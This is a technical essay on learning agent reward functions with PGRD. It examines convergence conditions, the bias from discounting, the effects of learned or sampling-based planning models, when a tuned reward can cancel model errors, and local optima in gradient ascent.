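The result also holds in a small continuing task. An agent at place 1 goes to place 2 with probability p and otherwise stays. At place 2 it makes the right choice, which earns an objective reward of 1, with probability q. It then returns to place 1 whatever it chose. The parameter θ₁ controls p and θ₂ controls q. In the long run the agent spends a share p/(1 + p) of its time at place 2, so U = pq/(1 + p).

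With β = 0, only the choice made immediately before a reward gets credit. The average update to θ₁ is therefore zero, and the average update to θ₂ is p/(1 + p) times the slope of q. This average update is not the gradient of any function. A function whose slope in θ₁ is zero everywhere does not vary with θ₁, so its slope in θ₂ cannot vary with θ₁ either. But the update to θ₂ depends on θ₁ through p. The same conclusion holds for β between 0 and 1, though the algebra is longer. The average update is a gradient only when β = 1.

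In this example the defect does little harm, since both parameters move in the right direction for any β above 0. Nota and Thomas also mention that temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn predictions of future reward, converges to a useful answer under suitable conditions, although it does not follow a gradient in general. But another of their examples ends with the worst possible result.

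Every episode lasts three steps, and one parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in all situations. On the first step, A earns 1 and B loses 1. On the second step, A loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100 on the third, while B earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A earns 99 per episode, and always choosing B loses 99. With a discount factor of 0, the update uses only immediate rewards. A is better by 2 on the first step and worse by 4 on the second, so every expected update makes B more likely, and the policy approaches the worst possible one, which always chooses B.

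If a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends, this becomes a task for PGRD with d = 0 and β = 0. The agent reward is θ for A and 0 for B. Rescaling the objective rewards to lie between 0 and 1 does not change the average direction of the updates. The rescaled task meets all the premises of Theorem 2, and with a positive λ, θ converges to a negative number. The agent therefore chooses B more than half the time and earns less for its designer than if it chose at random, as it would with no reward.

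Any β above 0.01 would fix this case, because the third step would then get enough credit. But if the large reward or loss came 500 steps later, even β = 0.99 would be too low. Nota and Thomas note that shared parameters like this one arise routinely when the agent sees only part of the state. A recency reward shares its parameters in the same way, with four weights for the whole grid. Planning further ahead does not lengthen the period over which PGRD assigns credit, because only β sets that period.

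A process that follows the gradient of an objective cannot cycle, because the objective would have to keep rising and still return to its starting value, but a process that follows some other direction can. According to Theorem 2, θ nonetheless converges to equilibrium points in every case. Without a proof, we can't tell which step rules out a cycle. The published learning curves don't suggest that PGRD cycles, although averaging over many trials could easily hide it.

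Setting β close enough to 1 remedies this. Nota proved that, in tasks with episodes, the bias is at most proportional to one minus the discount factor. If the discount factor approaches 1 at least as fast as the step size approaches 0, the updates lead to stationary points of the true, undiscounted objective. The proof assumes exact updates, but PGRD must estimate them from experience, and the variance of the estimates grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β)². Raising β that quickly would cancel the benefit of shrinking the steps. A slower increase might remove the bias and still let the noise vanish, but neither this proof nor Theorem 2, which keeps β fixed, establishes that.

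### The theorem and the experiments

None of the experiments with PGRD meets all the conditions of Theorem 2. In the foraging experiments, Sorg and colleagues used a constant step size for each agent and no penalty. They tuned α and β jointly for each planning depth, trying step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and six values of β from 0 to 0.99, so the learning curves show PGRD with well-tuned settings. A constant step size makes sense in runs of 5,000 steps, where θ still has to change a lot and its final jitter matters little.

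The limits of −1 and 1 that replaced the penalty also keep θ from growing without bound, but they allow it to stop at a limit while the gradient still points outward. The objective reward for eating a worm is exactly 1, so an agent that starts with the objective reward is already at the limit and can never raise its reward for eating. Sorg and colleagues also capped the total reward at the same limits, which adds more kinks because the reward stops changing with θ once it reaches the cap.

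Only two of the four experiments used a fixed model. In one, the bird had a map with the walls missing. The other used Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a robot arm with two links hangs from a fixed shoulder. The agent has three actions, which apply torque at the elbow, and it must swing the tip up to one arm's length above the shoulder. When it succeeds, it receives an objective reward of 1 and the arm returns to its resting position. Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model. The state consists of two angles and two velocities, all continuous, so the agent cannot calculate the best action for every state. It also cannot plan deeply enough to find the best action from its current state.

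The agent reward was a weighted sum of the objective reward and, separately for each action, the four state variables and the height of the tip. Sorg and colleagues report 13 features, although this list comes to 16. They averaged results over 80 trials of 50,000 steps each. The agents that kept the objective reward did worst, whether they planned six steps ahead (d = 6) or not at all (d = 0). PGRD improved the return at both depths, and its return was higher at d = 6 than at d = 0. The best return stayed below 0.0025, or less than one successful swing in 400 steps.

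Planning may have an advantage because six steps of lookahead show how the arm's height and speed will change, even though they rarely reach the goal. Once PGRD has put suitable weights on those features, the planner can use them to choose actions.

Acrobot satisfies the premise of a fixed model but not that of finiteness, because its states are continuous. Each agent again used a constant step size, 3 × 10⁻⁶ at d = 6 and 10⁻⁵ at d = 0. Because the model was perfect, the experiment shows that reward tuning can make up for a short planning depth, but it does not test whether tuning can make up for a wrong model.

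## Why the model must stay fixed

The Acrobot agent planned with the same perfect model throughout. In two of the four experiments with PGRD, however, the bird learned its model from experience while PGRD was tuning its reward. Sorg and colleagues point out that Theorem 2 requires a fixed model, though the algorithm also runs with one that changes.

### One θ, many policies

With a fixed model, the reward parameters θ determine the policy. The policy and the environment determine a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The chain's stationary distribution determines the objective return U(θ). If the model T changes, the return depends on both θ and T and becomes U(θ, T).

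Correcting the model of the two-action agent from the worked example can lower its return. Its model gave action A a probability of 0.8 of leading to place X, and with θ = (1, 0) it chose A with probability 0.673. Suppose that the true probability is 0.3, that action B never leads to X, and that the designer gets a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches X. The average reward is then about 0.20 per decision. If the agent corrects its model to 0.3 and keeps the same θ, the score of A falls from 0.72 to 0.27, the probability of choosing A falls to 0.567, and the average reward falls to 0.17, because θ suited the old model. To restore the old behaviour, PGRD would have to raise θ₁ from 1 to about 2.67.

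While the model is changing, PGRD's updates still point uphill on average for the current agent, apart from the bias due to β. But the convergence proof averages the updates over long stretches in which θ barely moves, and this average must depend on θ alone. If T drifts meanwhile, the differential equation changes, and a θ that is an equilibrium now may not be one later.

### Treating the model as memory

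The theorem already allows the agent to have a memory, which Sorg defines broadly enough to include any knowledge the agent gains from experience and uses in its decisions. One repair is therefore to count the learned model as part of the memory. Each θ would again define a single policy, which takes the current model as an input.

This fails for the model that the bird learned. It estimated each transition probability from counts:

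T(o′ | o, a) = n(o, a, o′) / Σ_x n(o, a, x),

where n(o, a, o′) is the number of times that action a has led from observation o to observation o′. All the counts together add up to the number of steps so far, so the bird never has the same memory twice. The combined chain of environment and memory visits each of its states at most once, and such a chain has no stationary distribution.

Capping the counts does not help, although a cap was harmless for the recency bonus. If the bird stops counting an action's outcomes after 1,000 tries, its model eventually stops changing, but the final model depends on chance. The chain then has a separate stationary distribution for each possible final model, but the theorem requires a unique one.

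The designer can get a weaker guarantee by letting the agent learn a model for a while and freezing it before running PGRD. Theorem 2 then applies, if its other premises hold, but only to the return that θ earns with that model.

A model built from a finite window of recent data could satisfy the premise even if it never stops changing. Suppose the bird remembers its last W transitions and recomputes its model from them at every step, using a default prediction for actions missing from the window. There are finitely many possible windows. If the bird can also get from any situation to any other, it always has some chance of reaching a given square and then going through one particular sequence of W steps, after which the window is the same whatever came before. The combined chain therefore has a unique stationary distribution.

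Related methods already use finite memory. In *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, Aberdeen (2025) stores information about past observations in a finite-state controller and follows the gradient of long-run average reward. Q-learning learns action scores by trial and error, and one version of it uses a finite window of observations. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) cites earlier work on that version's convergence and approximation error. Both methods use memory to make up for what the agent cannot see, not to hold a model for planning.

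The window has two drawbacks. First, its estimates always stay noisy. If a move fails with probability 0.1 and the window contains ten examples of it, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.095, almost as large as the probability itself. Second, the window lengthens the delay between an action and its effects. With W = 1,000, what the bird records now influences its plans for the next 1,000 steps. At β = 0.99, an action gets only 0.004% of the credit for a reward 1,000 steps later, so PGRD would miss most of the benefit of gathering useful data. Raising β to 0.999 would increase that share to 37%, but the variance of the gradient estimate would grow about a hundredfold.

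### A model that settles on the truth

If the bird sees the whole state and keeps trying every action everywhere, the transition probabilities it estimates from its counts converge to the true ones, however else it behaves. The surface U(θ, T) then converges too. The error in an estimated probability shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so with α_t = 1/t, the total change these errors can cause in θ after step t also shrinks to zero. Theorem 2 should therefore extend to this case, apart from the usual problem with kinks, although Sorg and colleagues do not prove it.

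Under softmax, the bird eventually tries every action, but the wait can be very long. With τ = 100, an action whose score is 0.2 below the best has a probability of about e⁻²⁰, or one in 500 million. If the low score comes from an error in the model, the bird may never collect the data needed to correct it.

The first foraging experiment belongs to this case. The bird saw its own square and the worm's, learned its model from counts, and started with the objective reward. Sorg and colleagues ran it for 5,000 steps at planning depths from 0 to 6 and averaged each learning curve over 130 trials. A bird with d = 6 can plan all the way to the worm, so it gained nothing from a different reward. Its return rose only because its model improved, and Sorg and colleagues judged from its learning curve that the model was quite accurate after about 1,500 steps. The function PGRD was maximizing therefore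 changed little for most of each run.

At depths below 6, birds with an adjustable reward did significantly better than birds that kept the objective reward. Both kinds learned the model, so model learning alone cannot explain the difference. Birds with the table reward approached the optimal return at every depth. The recency reward has four weights, which could not produce the best behaviour at depths under 3, so the return there levelled off below the optimum. At depths from 3 to 5, birds with the recency reward reached the optimum sooner than birds with the table reward, probably because PGRD had only those four weights to learn.

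These results show that PGRD can work while the agent is still learning its model. Sorg and colleagues did not run the same bird agents with a correct model from the start, so we can't tell how much the changing model reduced performance.

### A model that depends on behaviour

When the agent sees only part of the state, what it learns depends on what it does. For example, suppose a bird can see the worm only when standing on it. If the bird checks the ends of the other two corridors in turn after each meal, it needs 1.5 visits per worm on average, so it finds a worm on two thirds of its visits. If it picks one of the three ends at random each time, it finds a worm on one third of them. Its model of what happens on arriving at the end of a corridor therefore converges to a different probability in each case, even though the world is the same.

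Sorg and colleagues tested such a bird in their third experiment, with the recency reward and 260 trials. The bird learned its model as if it could see everything, so the model predicted worms at the ends of all the corridors, with probabilities based on how often the bird had found them there. With the objective reward, birds that planned to depths of 1, 2 and 6 ate less than a bird with d = 0, which wanders at random until it stands on a worm. The planning birds probably kept checking the same place, like the earlier bird with unlimited planning.

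PGRD improved the return at all depths, slightly at d = 0 and much more when the bird planned. Planning helped the birds that adapted their reward but hurt those that did not. Sorg also tried the table reward in this world, but it did poorly because its entries cannot depend on where the bird has already looked.

The learning curves cannot show whether θ settled in individual runs. Two-timescale stochastic approximation, which studies pairs of learning processes that run at different speeds, could provide a theoretical answer. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* as a way to run a nested loop without waiting for the inner loop to finish. The fast process behaves as if the slow one were fixed, and the slow process behaves as if the fast one had already settled. For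 PGRD, the model would be the fast process and the reward the slow one.

Mahadevan and colleagues prove that both processes converge with probability one under several conditions:

- the slow step size becomes negligible compared with the fast one;
- the random process behind the updates has a unique stationary distribution;
- the average updates change at a limited rate as the parameters change;
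- the fast process has a single stable equilibrium for each value of the slow parameters;
- the slow process has a single stable equilibrium.

PGRD with a learned model has trouble meeting most of these conditions. Mahadevan and colleagues consider one random process with one stationary distribution, but changes in the reward and the model alter the bird's behaviour and hence the process. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (2024) allows the process to change in this way if every state remains reachable from every other for all values of both sets of parameters. The limit on the rate of change is a problem because the gradient through the planner jumps where actions tie. θ is also unlikely to have a single equilibrium, because U often has several local optima.

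The model may also have several equilibria, even for one fixed θ. A bird that expects worms at the corridor ends may search there and keep finding them, while a bird that expects few may wander, find few, and continue to expect few. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) extends the theory to fast processes with more than one possible equilibrium. But the extension requires the fast process to eventually stay in a region from which it would approach the right equilibrium for every value of the slow parameters. This would be hard to check in advance for a planning agent.

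The designer can at least choose step sizes that meet the condition. A probability estimated from counts moves 1/n of the way towards the n-th outcome, so the model's step size shrinks roughly as 1/t. The reward's step size must shrink faster but still have an infinite sum. The sequence 1/(t log t) meets both requirements, but it adds up to only 0.69 between step one million and step one trillion, so θ would barely move in that time. It is better to give recent data more weight, for example with a model step of t^(−0.6) and a reward step of 1/t.

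In the experiments, the learning speeds were the reverse of what this theory requires. The reward's step size was constant while the model's kept shrinking, so in the long run the reward changed faster than the model.

*Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves convergence, with a rate, for parameters confined to a bounded set, as in the PGRD experiments. The distance between the fast process and its moving equilibrium is at most proportional to the sum of a noise term, roughly the square root of the fast step size, and a lag term, the slow step size divided by the fast one. The result holds even when the two step sizes differ by only a logarithmic factor.

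Even if all the conditions held, θ would not necessarily end up near a local optimum. Let T*(θ) be the model the agent settles on when its reward parameters are θ. The designer wants to maximize U(θ, T*(θ)), where θ also affects the return by changing the model. PGRD holds the current model constant when it differentiates the policy, so its slow updates to θ omit this effect.

Let m be one number in the model that settles at θ, and let the return be U = 0.2 + 0.1m − 0.05θ². With m held constant, the slope in θ is −0.1θ, so the ascent stops at θ = 0, where the return is 0.2. With m = θ, the return is 0.2 + 0.1θ − 0.05θ², which peaks at 0.25 when θ = 1. A reward that encourages exploration can have this structure, because it lowers the return now and improves the model later.

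### A model that never settles

A model can also keep changing indefinitely, either because the model and the behaviour keep changing each other in a cycle or because the agent updates its model with a constant step size. In the second case, a long-run average return may still exist for each θ, as it does with a finite window. Fixing the model does not help if the environment itself keeps changing, because U(θ) changes with the environment.

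*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes the same difficulty from the reward learner's side. It treats the reward learner as an agent whose actions are reward functions and whose environment includes the planner. The planner is a stationary part of that environment if its model is fixed, but if it learns its model, the same reward function can have different effects at different times.

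Bratman and colleagues tested planning with a given model and with a learned model in a simulated taxi that carries a passenger from one of four places to another. A Q-learning program chose among 36 reward functions according to the taxi's situation. When the planner had a given model and less than about 4 milliseconds per decision, this worked much better than planning with the objective reward. When the planner learned its model, the program did badly, and Bratman and colleagues suggest that this may be because the planner kept changing. A learned model is also less accurate at first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of change.

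In two larger foraging worlds, Bratman and colleagues used PGRD with a planner that learned its model and took a random action 10% of the time. Agents with tuned rewards outperformed those with the objective reward at every planning budget tested, partly because the tuned rewards encouraged exploration, which made the model improve faster. A changing model can therefore also help the designer, even though PGRD's gradient captures little of the benefit of improving it.

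### The planner must hold still too

A model can stay fixed while the way the agent plans with it changes. The planner described so far examines every outcome that the model allows, which is impractical in large worlds. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, extends PGRD to two planners that examine only a sample of those outcomes.

Sparse Sampling draws C possible next states from the model for each action, then does the same from each of those states. With four actions and C = 2, a tree three moves deep has 512 paths, however many states the world has. The agent's scores depend on which tree it draws, but the reward doesn't affect the draw, because the agent can draw the whole tree before applying the reward.

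The tree therefore counts as another random event in the environment. Its probability does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient, as the true transition probabilities do. Sorg and colleagues state, again without proof, that PGRD with Sparse Sampling converges as in Theorem 2. The argument looks sound for a fixed model, though the random trees make the gradient estimate noisier.

UCT, the other planner, simulates N trajectories from the current state, one after another. Within each trajectory, it picks the action with the highest value of

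Q(s, a, k) + c √(log n(s, k) / n(s, a, k)),

where Q is the average return after taking action a in state s at step k of earlier trajectories, the counts n record how often UCT has been there and tried that action, and c sets the amount of exploration. Q depends on the agent reward, so θ affects which parts of the tree UCT explores. The gradient in PGRD's UCT version ignores this. Sorg and colleagues justify the approximation by pointing out that UCT's scores converge to those of full planning as N grows, so the order of exploration stops mattering. Their experiments used N = 100.

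UCT always follows the highest value, so a small change in θ usually leaves the tree unchanged but occasionally sends a trajectory down a different branch. The ignored effect of θ on the tree therefore appears as jumps in U(θ), which no gradient can detect. If U rose by 0.01 between jumps and fell by 0.02 at each one, the gradient would point towards higher U almost everywhere, but following it would steadily lower returns. Sorg and colleagues describe the UCT version as approximate and claim convergence only for Sparse Sampling.

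### Results with sampling planners

Sorg and colleagues tested both versions in Marble Maze, a 5×5 grid with eight pits. The agent earns an objective reward of 1 for reaching the corner opposite its start, and falling into a pit sends it back. Every trial used a new random maze, and the agent learned its model from counts, so the model was not fixed in these experiments either.

They compared learned rewards with a standard remedy for short plans, adding an estimated value L(s) at the last state of each plan. Adding γL(s′) − L(s) to the reward for every step has the same effect, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only L at the end and a constant. PGRD could therefore tune both kinds of agent. With Sparse Sampling, C = 2 and plans of one to four moves, the general rewards came close to optimal behaviour and beat the end-of-plan values. The same happened with UCT and plans of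 up to 15 moves, in a version of the maze where moves never failed. The general rewards probably did better because sampling causes errors all along a plan, and only they can correct those errors where they occur.

In the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, Sorg had PGRD tune the reward of a UCT player over 50,000 games against a fixed opponent that also used UCT. The reward was a weighted sum over the 64 squares of the board. How it compared with end-of-plan values built from the same 64 features depended on the length of the plans:

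| Planning horizon | Learned reward compared with end-of-plan values |
|---|---|
| 2 moves | No better |
| 16 moves | Better than all the alternatives tested |
| 32 moves | No significant difference between the best of each |

Sorg suggests that 100 trajectories are too few for plans of 32 moves, and that the scores are therefore too biased for either method to correct. This null result concerns only the comparison between the two methods. PGRD improved on the objective reward at all three horizons.

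Tuning the reward also takes time that the agent could spend planning. In later Othello experiments, Bratman and colleagues found that PGRD nearly doubled the time per decision at their largest setting. But when players had the same time per decision, those with tuned rewards scored higher than those that spent all of that time planning.

In 2016, Guo and colleagues applied the method to Atari games. A neural network computed a bonus from the last four screen images, and UCT planned with the game score plus this bonus, using the game emulator as its model. Only the bonus changed during learning. The learned bonus significantly improved UCT's score in 18 of 25 games, and by more than tenfold in four of them. In 15 of the 18, UCT with the bonus also beat versions of UCT that spent a similar amount of time on longer or more numerous trajectories.

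Guo and colleagues found that noise in the original PGRD's gradient estimates could make the network's parameters diverge, so they switched to a variant that subtracts the average reward from each reward before assigning credit. Their update also omits the penalty that Theorem 2 requires.

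## When some reward can cancel a wrong model

With a fixed model, PGRD performs gradient ascent on a fixed function U(θ), which depends partly on the model. Theorem 3 of Sorg and colleagues shows that, with a table reward, an agent that plans to infinite depth using any model T can follow exactly the same policies as an agent that doesn't plan at all. A wrong model therefore doesn't lower the maximum of U(θ), and a perfect search over θ could fully make up for the model's error.

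### The formula and its proof

Suppose the designer wants the planner to give action a the score C(o, a) after observation o. The scores can be any numbers. Sorg and colleagues set the agent reward to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b C(o′, b).

The subtracted term is the future value that the planner's model predicts for the action. The planner adds this amount back, which leaves C. Suppose the bird's map lacks the walls, so the model predicts that moving down from one corridor reaches a worm in the next. The designer wants this useless move to score 0.5, and the best score on the worm's square is 1. If γ = 0.95 and moves never fail, the reward for moving down is 0.5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45. The planner then adds 0.95, the discounted value of the worm's square, and arrives at 0.5.

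The proof uses the Bellman optimality equation, which the scores of an infinite-depth planner satisfy:

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b Q(o′, b).

Substituting C for Q on the right-hand side cancels the two sums and leaves C(o, a), so C is a solution. To show that it is the only one, let D be the largest difference between two solutions over all o and a. Averaging and taking maxima cannot enlarge a difference, so the right-hand sides differ by at most γD. So D is at most γD, and since γ is below 1, D is zero. The planner therefore returns C, whatever T is.

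Conversely, an agent with d = 0 can use a planner's table of computed scores as its reward. Planning therefore neither removes nor adds policies when the reward is a table, but it can add some when the reward is compact, like the recency reward.

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same formula for model-predictive control, with costs to minimize instead of rewards. For C they use Q*, the best achievable discounted scores in the real system. Then the modified cost equals the original cost if the model is correct. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) uses their result to restore a controller's performance by tuning it online.

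### Finite planning depth

Sorg and colleagues prove the theorem for infinite planning and call the extension to finite depth straightforward, but they do not give the proof. The formula above has to change for finite depth, because the reward deducts the whole future value that the model predicts, and a short plan ends before the planner has added all of it back. The resulting absolute error in a score can reach γ^(d+1) times the largest absolute value of max_b C(o, b), which is 70% of that value at d = 6 and γ = 0.95.

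A simpler reward avoids the problem:

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − max_b C(o, b).

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores at the same observation, so subtracting the best score from all of them leaves the policy unchanged. Using the shifted scores as rewards gives the best action at every observation a reward of 0 and the others negative rewards. At d = 0, the planner's scores are these rewards. At d = 1, the planner adds γ times the best score at the next observation, which is 0, so the scores stay the same. The same holds for each further step, so these rewards, which do not depend on the model T, produce the desired policy at any depth.

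Gros and Zanon handle finite plans by adding a terminal cost, which gives each plan the value of its final state. The two solutions are closely related because spreading end-of-plan values along the plan, as in the Marble Maze experiments, turns the reward of Theorem 3 into the simpler reward.

### What the theorem requires

The reward needs a separate adjustable entry for each pair of observation and action, because the formula can call for a different correction for each pair. A less flexible reward may cancel only small errors. In a simple linear control task from *Learning-based MPC from Big Data Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a controller with an adjustable cost function compensated for small errors in its model but not for large ones. A controller that could also adjust its model performed close to the optimum at every error size tested.

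Softmax lets a table of scores represent any policy that gives every action a positive probability. To obtain such a policy μ, the designer can set C(o, a) = (1/τ) log μ(a | o). The agent cannot follow a deterministic policy exactly, but it can approximate one as closely as the designer likes. An agent that always took the top-scoring action could follow deterministic policies exactly but could not mix actions in chosen proportions.

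The observations must also contain enough information for a good policy. C(o, a) depends only on the current observation, so cancelling the model gives the agent the best policy that reacts to that observation alone, which may still be poor. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, so even perfectly cancelling the model's errors would not have supplied the memory that the table reward lacked.

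When these conditions hold, Sorg and colleagues conclude that a good reward can overcome an "arbitrarily poor model". They claim only that such a reward exists. To compute it from the formula, the designer would need good scores C, and anyone who has them already knows how the agent should act. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) acknowledges the same difficulty in the control version, where finding the right costs requires the optimal value functions of the real system. The reward therefore has to be learned, and Sorg warns that gradient ascent may not reach the best one.

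### Correcting the model after tuning

The formula contains T, so a reward that cancels one wrong model may not suit another model, even a correct one. For example, suppose a world has two states, s1 and s2, with an objective reward of 1 in s1 and 0 in s2. The action "stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "go" moves it to the other state. The agent's model wrongly predicts that neither action moves it. The best policy is to go from s2 to s1 and stay there, which gives an objective return of 1.

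Let γ = 0.9, and let the desired scores be

C(s1, stay) = 1, C(s1, go) = 0, C(s2, stay) = 0, C(s2, go) = 20.

Since the model predicts no movement, each reward is the score minus 0.9 times the best score in the same state:

R(s1, stay) = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

R(s1, go) = 0 − 0.9 = −0.9

R(s2, stay) = 0 − 18 = −18

R(s2, go) = 20 − 18 = 2

The planner recovers the scores C, and an agent that takes the top-scoring action behaves optimally.

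Now suppose that someone corrects the model and keeps the reward. Staying in s1 for ever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to the agent. Alternating between the states brings −0.9 on leaving s1 and 2 on leaving s2, so from s1 it is worth

(−0.9 + 0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74.

The agent therefore alternates, and its objective return falls from 1 to 0.5. One step of lookahead is enough to cause this. This agent had been behaving perfectly, yet it loses much more than in the earlier example with places X and Y.

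With other scores in s2, the same correction can do no damage or even more:

| Scores in s2 (stay, go) | Rewards in s2 (stay, go) | Return with the wrong model | Return after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 20 | −18, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 19, 20 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |

With scores of 19 and 20, the corrected planner can go to s2 and collect a reward of 1 at every step by staying there. This is worth 10 from s2 and 8.1 from s1, accounting for the move, so the agent settles in s2, which is worthless to its designer.

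*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that explains the harmless case. Two sets of transition probabilities lead to the same optimal policy if the expected value of the next state differs between them by the same constant for every state and action. With C(s2, go) = 1, the best score is 1 in both states, so the expected value of the next state is 1 wherever the agent goes. With C(s2, go) = 20, the correction raises the expected value of leaving s1 by 19 but doesn't change the expected value of staying. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If C(s2, stay) is 0, the agent still behaves well after the correction for any positive C(s2, go) up to about 12.1.

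Before the model is corrected, PGRD cannot distinguish rewards that will still work after the correction from those that won't. Under a model in which the agent never changes state, only the difference between the two rewards in a state affects the agent's choice, so adding 5 to both has no effect. Without a penalty or limits on the parameters, each PGRD update raises one of the two rewards by as much as it lowers the other, so their sum keeps its starting value. Following the exact gradient with all four rewards starting at zero gives a reward that still works after the correction, but starting with high rewards for both actions in s2 may not.

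A tuned reward is therefore not a reliable description of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) includes a world model in its definition of the reward design problem. Its method treats the designed reward as a proxy and infers the true reward from the proxy and the decision problem the designer intended. A robot given only the reward of 2 for leaving s2 might infer that its designer wanted it to visit s2 often.

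The damage in the example comes from changing the model while keeping the reward fixed. Martinsen, Lekkas and Gros (2020), in *Combining system identification with reinforcement learning-based MPC*, study controllers that use Q-learning to improve performance while also fitting the model to data, with priority given to performance when the two goals conflict. One of their methods looks for the most accurate model among the settings where the Q-learning objective is stationary. It was among the four best of six methods in simulations of a simple linear system.

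Improving the model can also help a lot if tuning continues. In *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (2026), a controller learned to follow circular and square paths, and its cost at episode 20 was half as high when it fitted its model to data during tuning as when it did not. PGRD could also resume in the two-state world after the correction, but recovery might take very long. With τ = 100 and infinite planning, the alternating agent would choose to stay in s1 less than once in ten quadrillion visits, so it would almost never experience the better behaviour.

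### Writing the policy into the reward

A designer can avoid the danger of a later correction to the model by choosing a reward that makes the model irrelevant. Sorg gives the extreme case, a reward of 0 for the action that a chosen policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. An agent that maximizes this reward follows the policy whatever its model or planning depth. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a related result, that in any environment every policy is optimal under some reward function.

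Such a reward existed in the foraging experiments, even though Sorg and colleagues limited rewards to between −1 and 1. At τ = 100, a difference of 1 makes the prescribed action e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as any other. The walls missing from the bird's map therefore did not lower the best return that a table reward could achieve.

But this hardly repairs the model, because the table now stores the right action for every observation, as it would for an agent with d = 0, and the planner's tree search only returns the numbers in the table. In the experiment with the missing walls, the agent that did not plan learned fastest. An agent with a policy written into its reward also gains nothing from a better model. If someone opened a shortcut between two corridors and added it to the bird's map, the bird would still take the old route.

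Sorg extends the theorem to policies that depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and notes that a designer could move all of an agent's computation into its reward function. He takes this as a reason to count the computation used by the reward function when comparing agents. This possibility also weakens the theorem as an argument for reward tuning, because a sufficiently flexible reward can replace the planner entirely.

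Not every cancelling reward replaces the planner in this way. In the two-state world, the best achievable discounted scores under the true dynamics are 10 for staying in s1, 9.1 for leaving it, 8.1 for staying in s2 and 9 for leaving it. If the designer uses these for C, the rewards under the wrong model come out as follows:

| Action | Objective reward | Cancelling reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in s1 | 1 | 1 |
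| Go from s1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stay in s2 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from s2 | 0 | 0.9 |

This reward differs from the objective reward only for going, the one action the model gets wrong. It also still works once the model is corrected, because staying in s1 is then worth 10 and alternating only about 4.8. But PGRD evaluates a reward by the behaviour it produces, and this one produces the same top-scoring actions as the reward that failed. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the search to end at the more sensible of the two.

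### Rewards that carry over to other environments

Sorg argues that designed rewards tend to generalize well across environments. A reward affects behaviour through the model, so when the environment and the model change, the planner can find new behaviour that suits the same reward. With a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, for example, the planner chooses the route, whereas the reward of 0 or −1 specifies it.

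His evidence comes from two small foraging worlds. In Dark Room, the agent cannot tell apart two adjacent squares in the middle, and its model makes false predictions about leaving them. With the objective reward, it keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side. In Windy World, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and moves from the fan's square fail 95% of the time. The model assumes that the agent's movements do not depend on where the worm is, so the agent tries to push through instead of walking around.

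In both worlds, the agent reward was a weighted sum of three features:

- the objective reward;
- a measure of how badly the model has recently predicted the outcome of an action;
- a bonus for rarely tried actions, which shrinks with each try.

Sorg searched for the best weights in each world by simulation, without PGRD, and then tried each result in the other world. The average objective reward per step was:

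| Agent reward | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best weights for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best weights for Windy World | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Optimal behaviour that avoids the difficult squares | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In Windy World, the weights for Dark Room achieved 97% of the return of the best weights and more than twice the return of the objective reward. Both sets of weights put a large negative weight on prediction error, so the agent avoided squares that its model predicted poorly.

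The result supports Sorg's claim for rewards of this kind, though he calls the result small and preliminary. It does not extend to the table rewards of Theorem 3. A table entry refers to one observation and one action, so it has no meaning in a world with different observations. Even where the observations match, the entry corrects a particular error of one model. The three-feature reward refers to the agent's own prediction errors, wherever they occur, but no theorem guarantees that three weights can cancel an arbitrary model.

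This reward should also cope better if the model is later corrected. As the predictions improve, the penalty for prediction error shrinks towards zero, and the bonus for rarely tried actions shrinks with experience. This leaves the objective reward multiplied by a positive number, which suits an agent that can plan far enough with a correct model.

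## Local optima and other places where the ascent stops

Even if some reward would cancel a model's errors, gradient ascent may not reach it. PGRD climbs U(θ) from its starting point and can stop, or nearly stop, far below the best value.

### Optima, saddles, plateaus and kinks

Suppose an agent comes to two forks in turn, and at the second it cannot tell which way it went at the first. Going left at both earns 1, going right at both earns 0.8, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent goes left with probability p at the first fork and q at the second, its average reward per round is

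pq + 0.8(1 − p)(1 − q).

An agent that always goes right earns 0.8, and changing either probability slightly lowers its return, so it is at a local optimum. The gradient is zero at p = q = 4/9, but this is a saddle point. Raising both probabilities or lowering both increases the return, while raising one and lowering the other reduces it. The return at the saddle is only 0.44, and ascent slows down near it because the gradient is small.

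On a plateau, U barely changes in any direction over a whole region. At a kink, the slope changes abruptly, which can happen where two plans tie. If the kink forms a ridge, gradient steps cross back and forth over it and make little progress along it.

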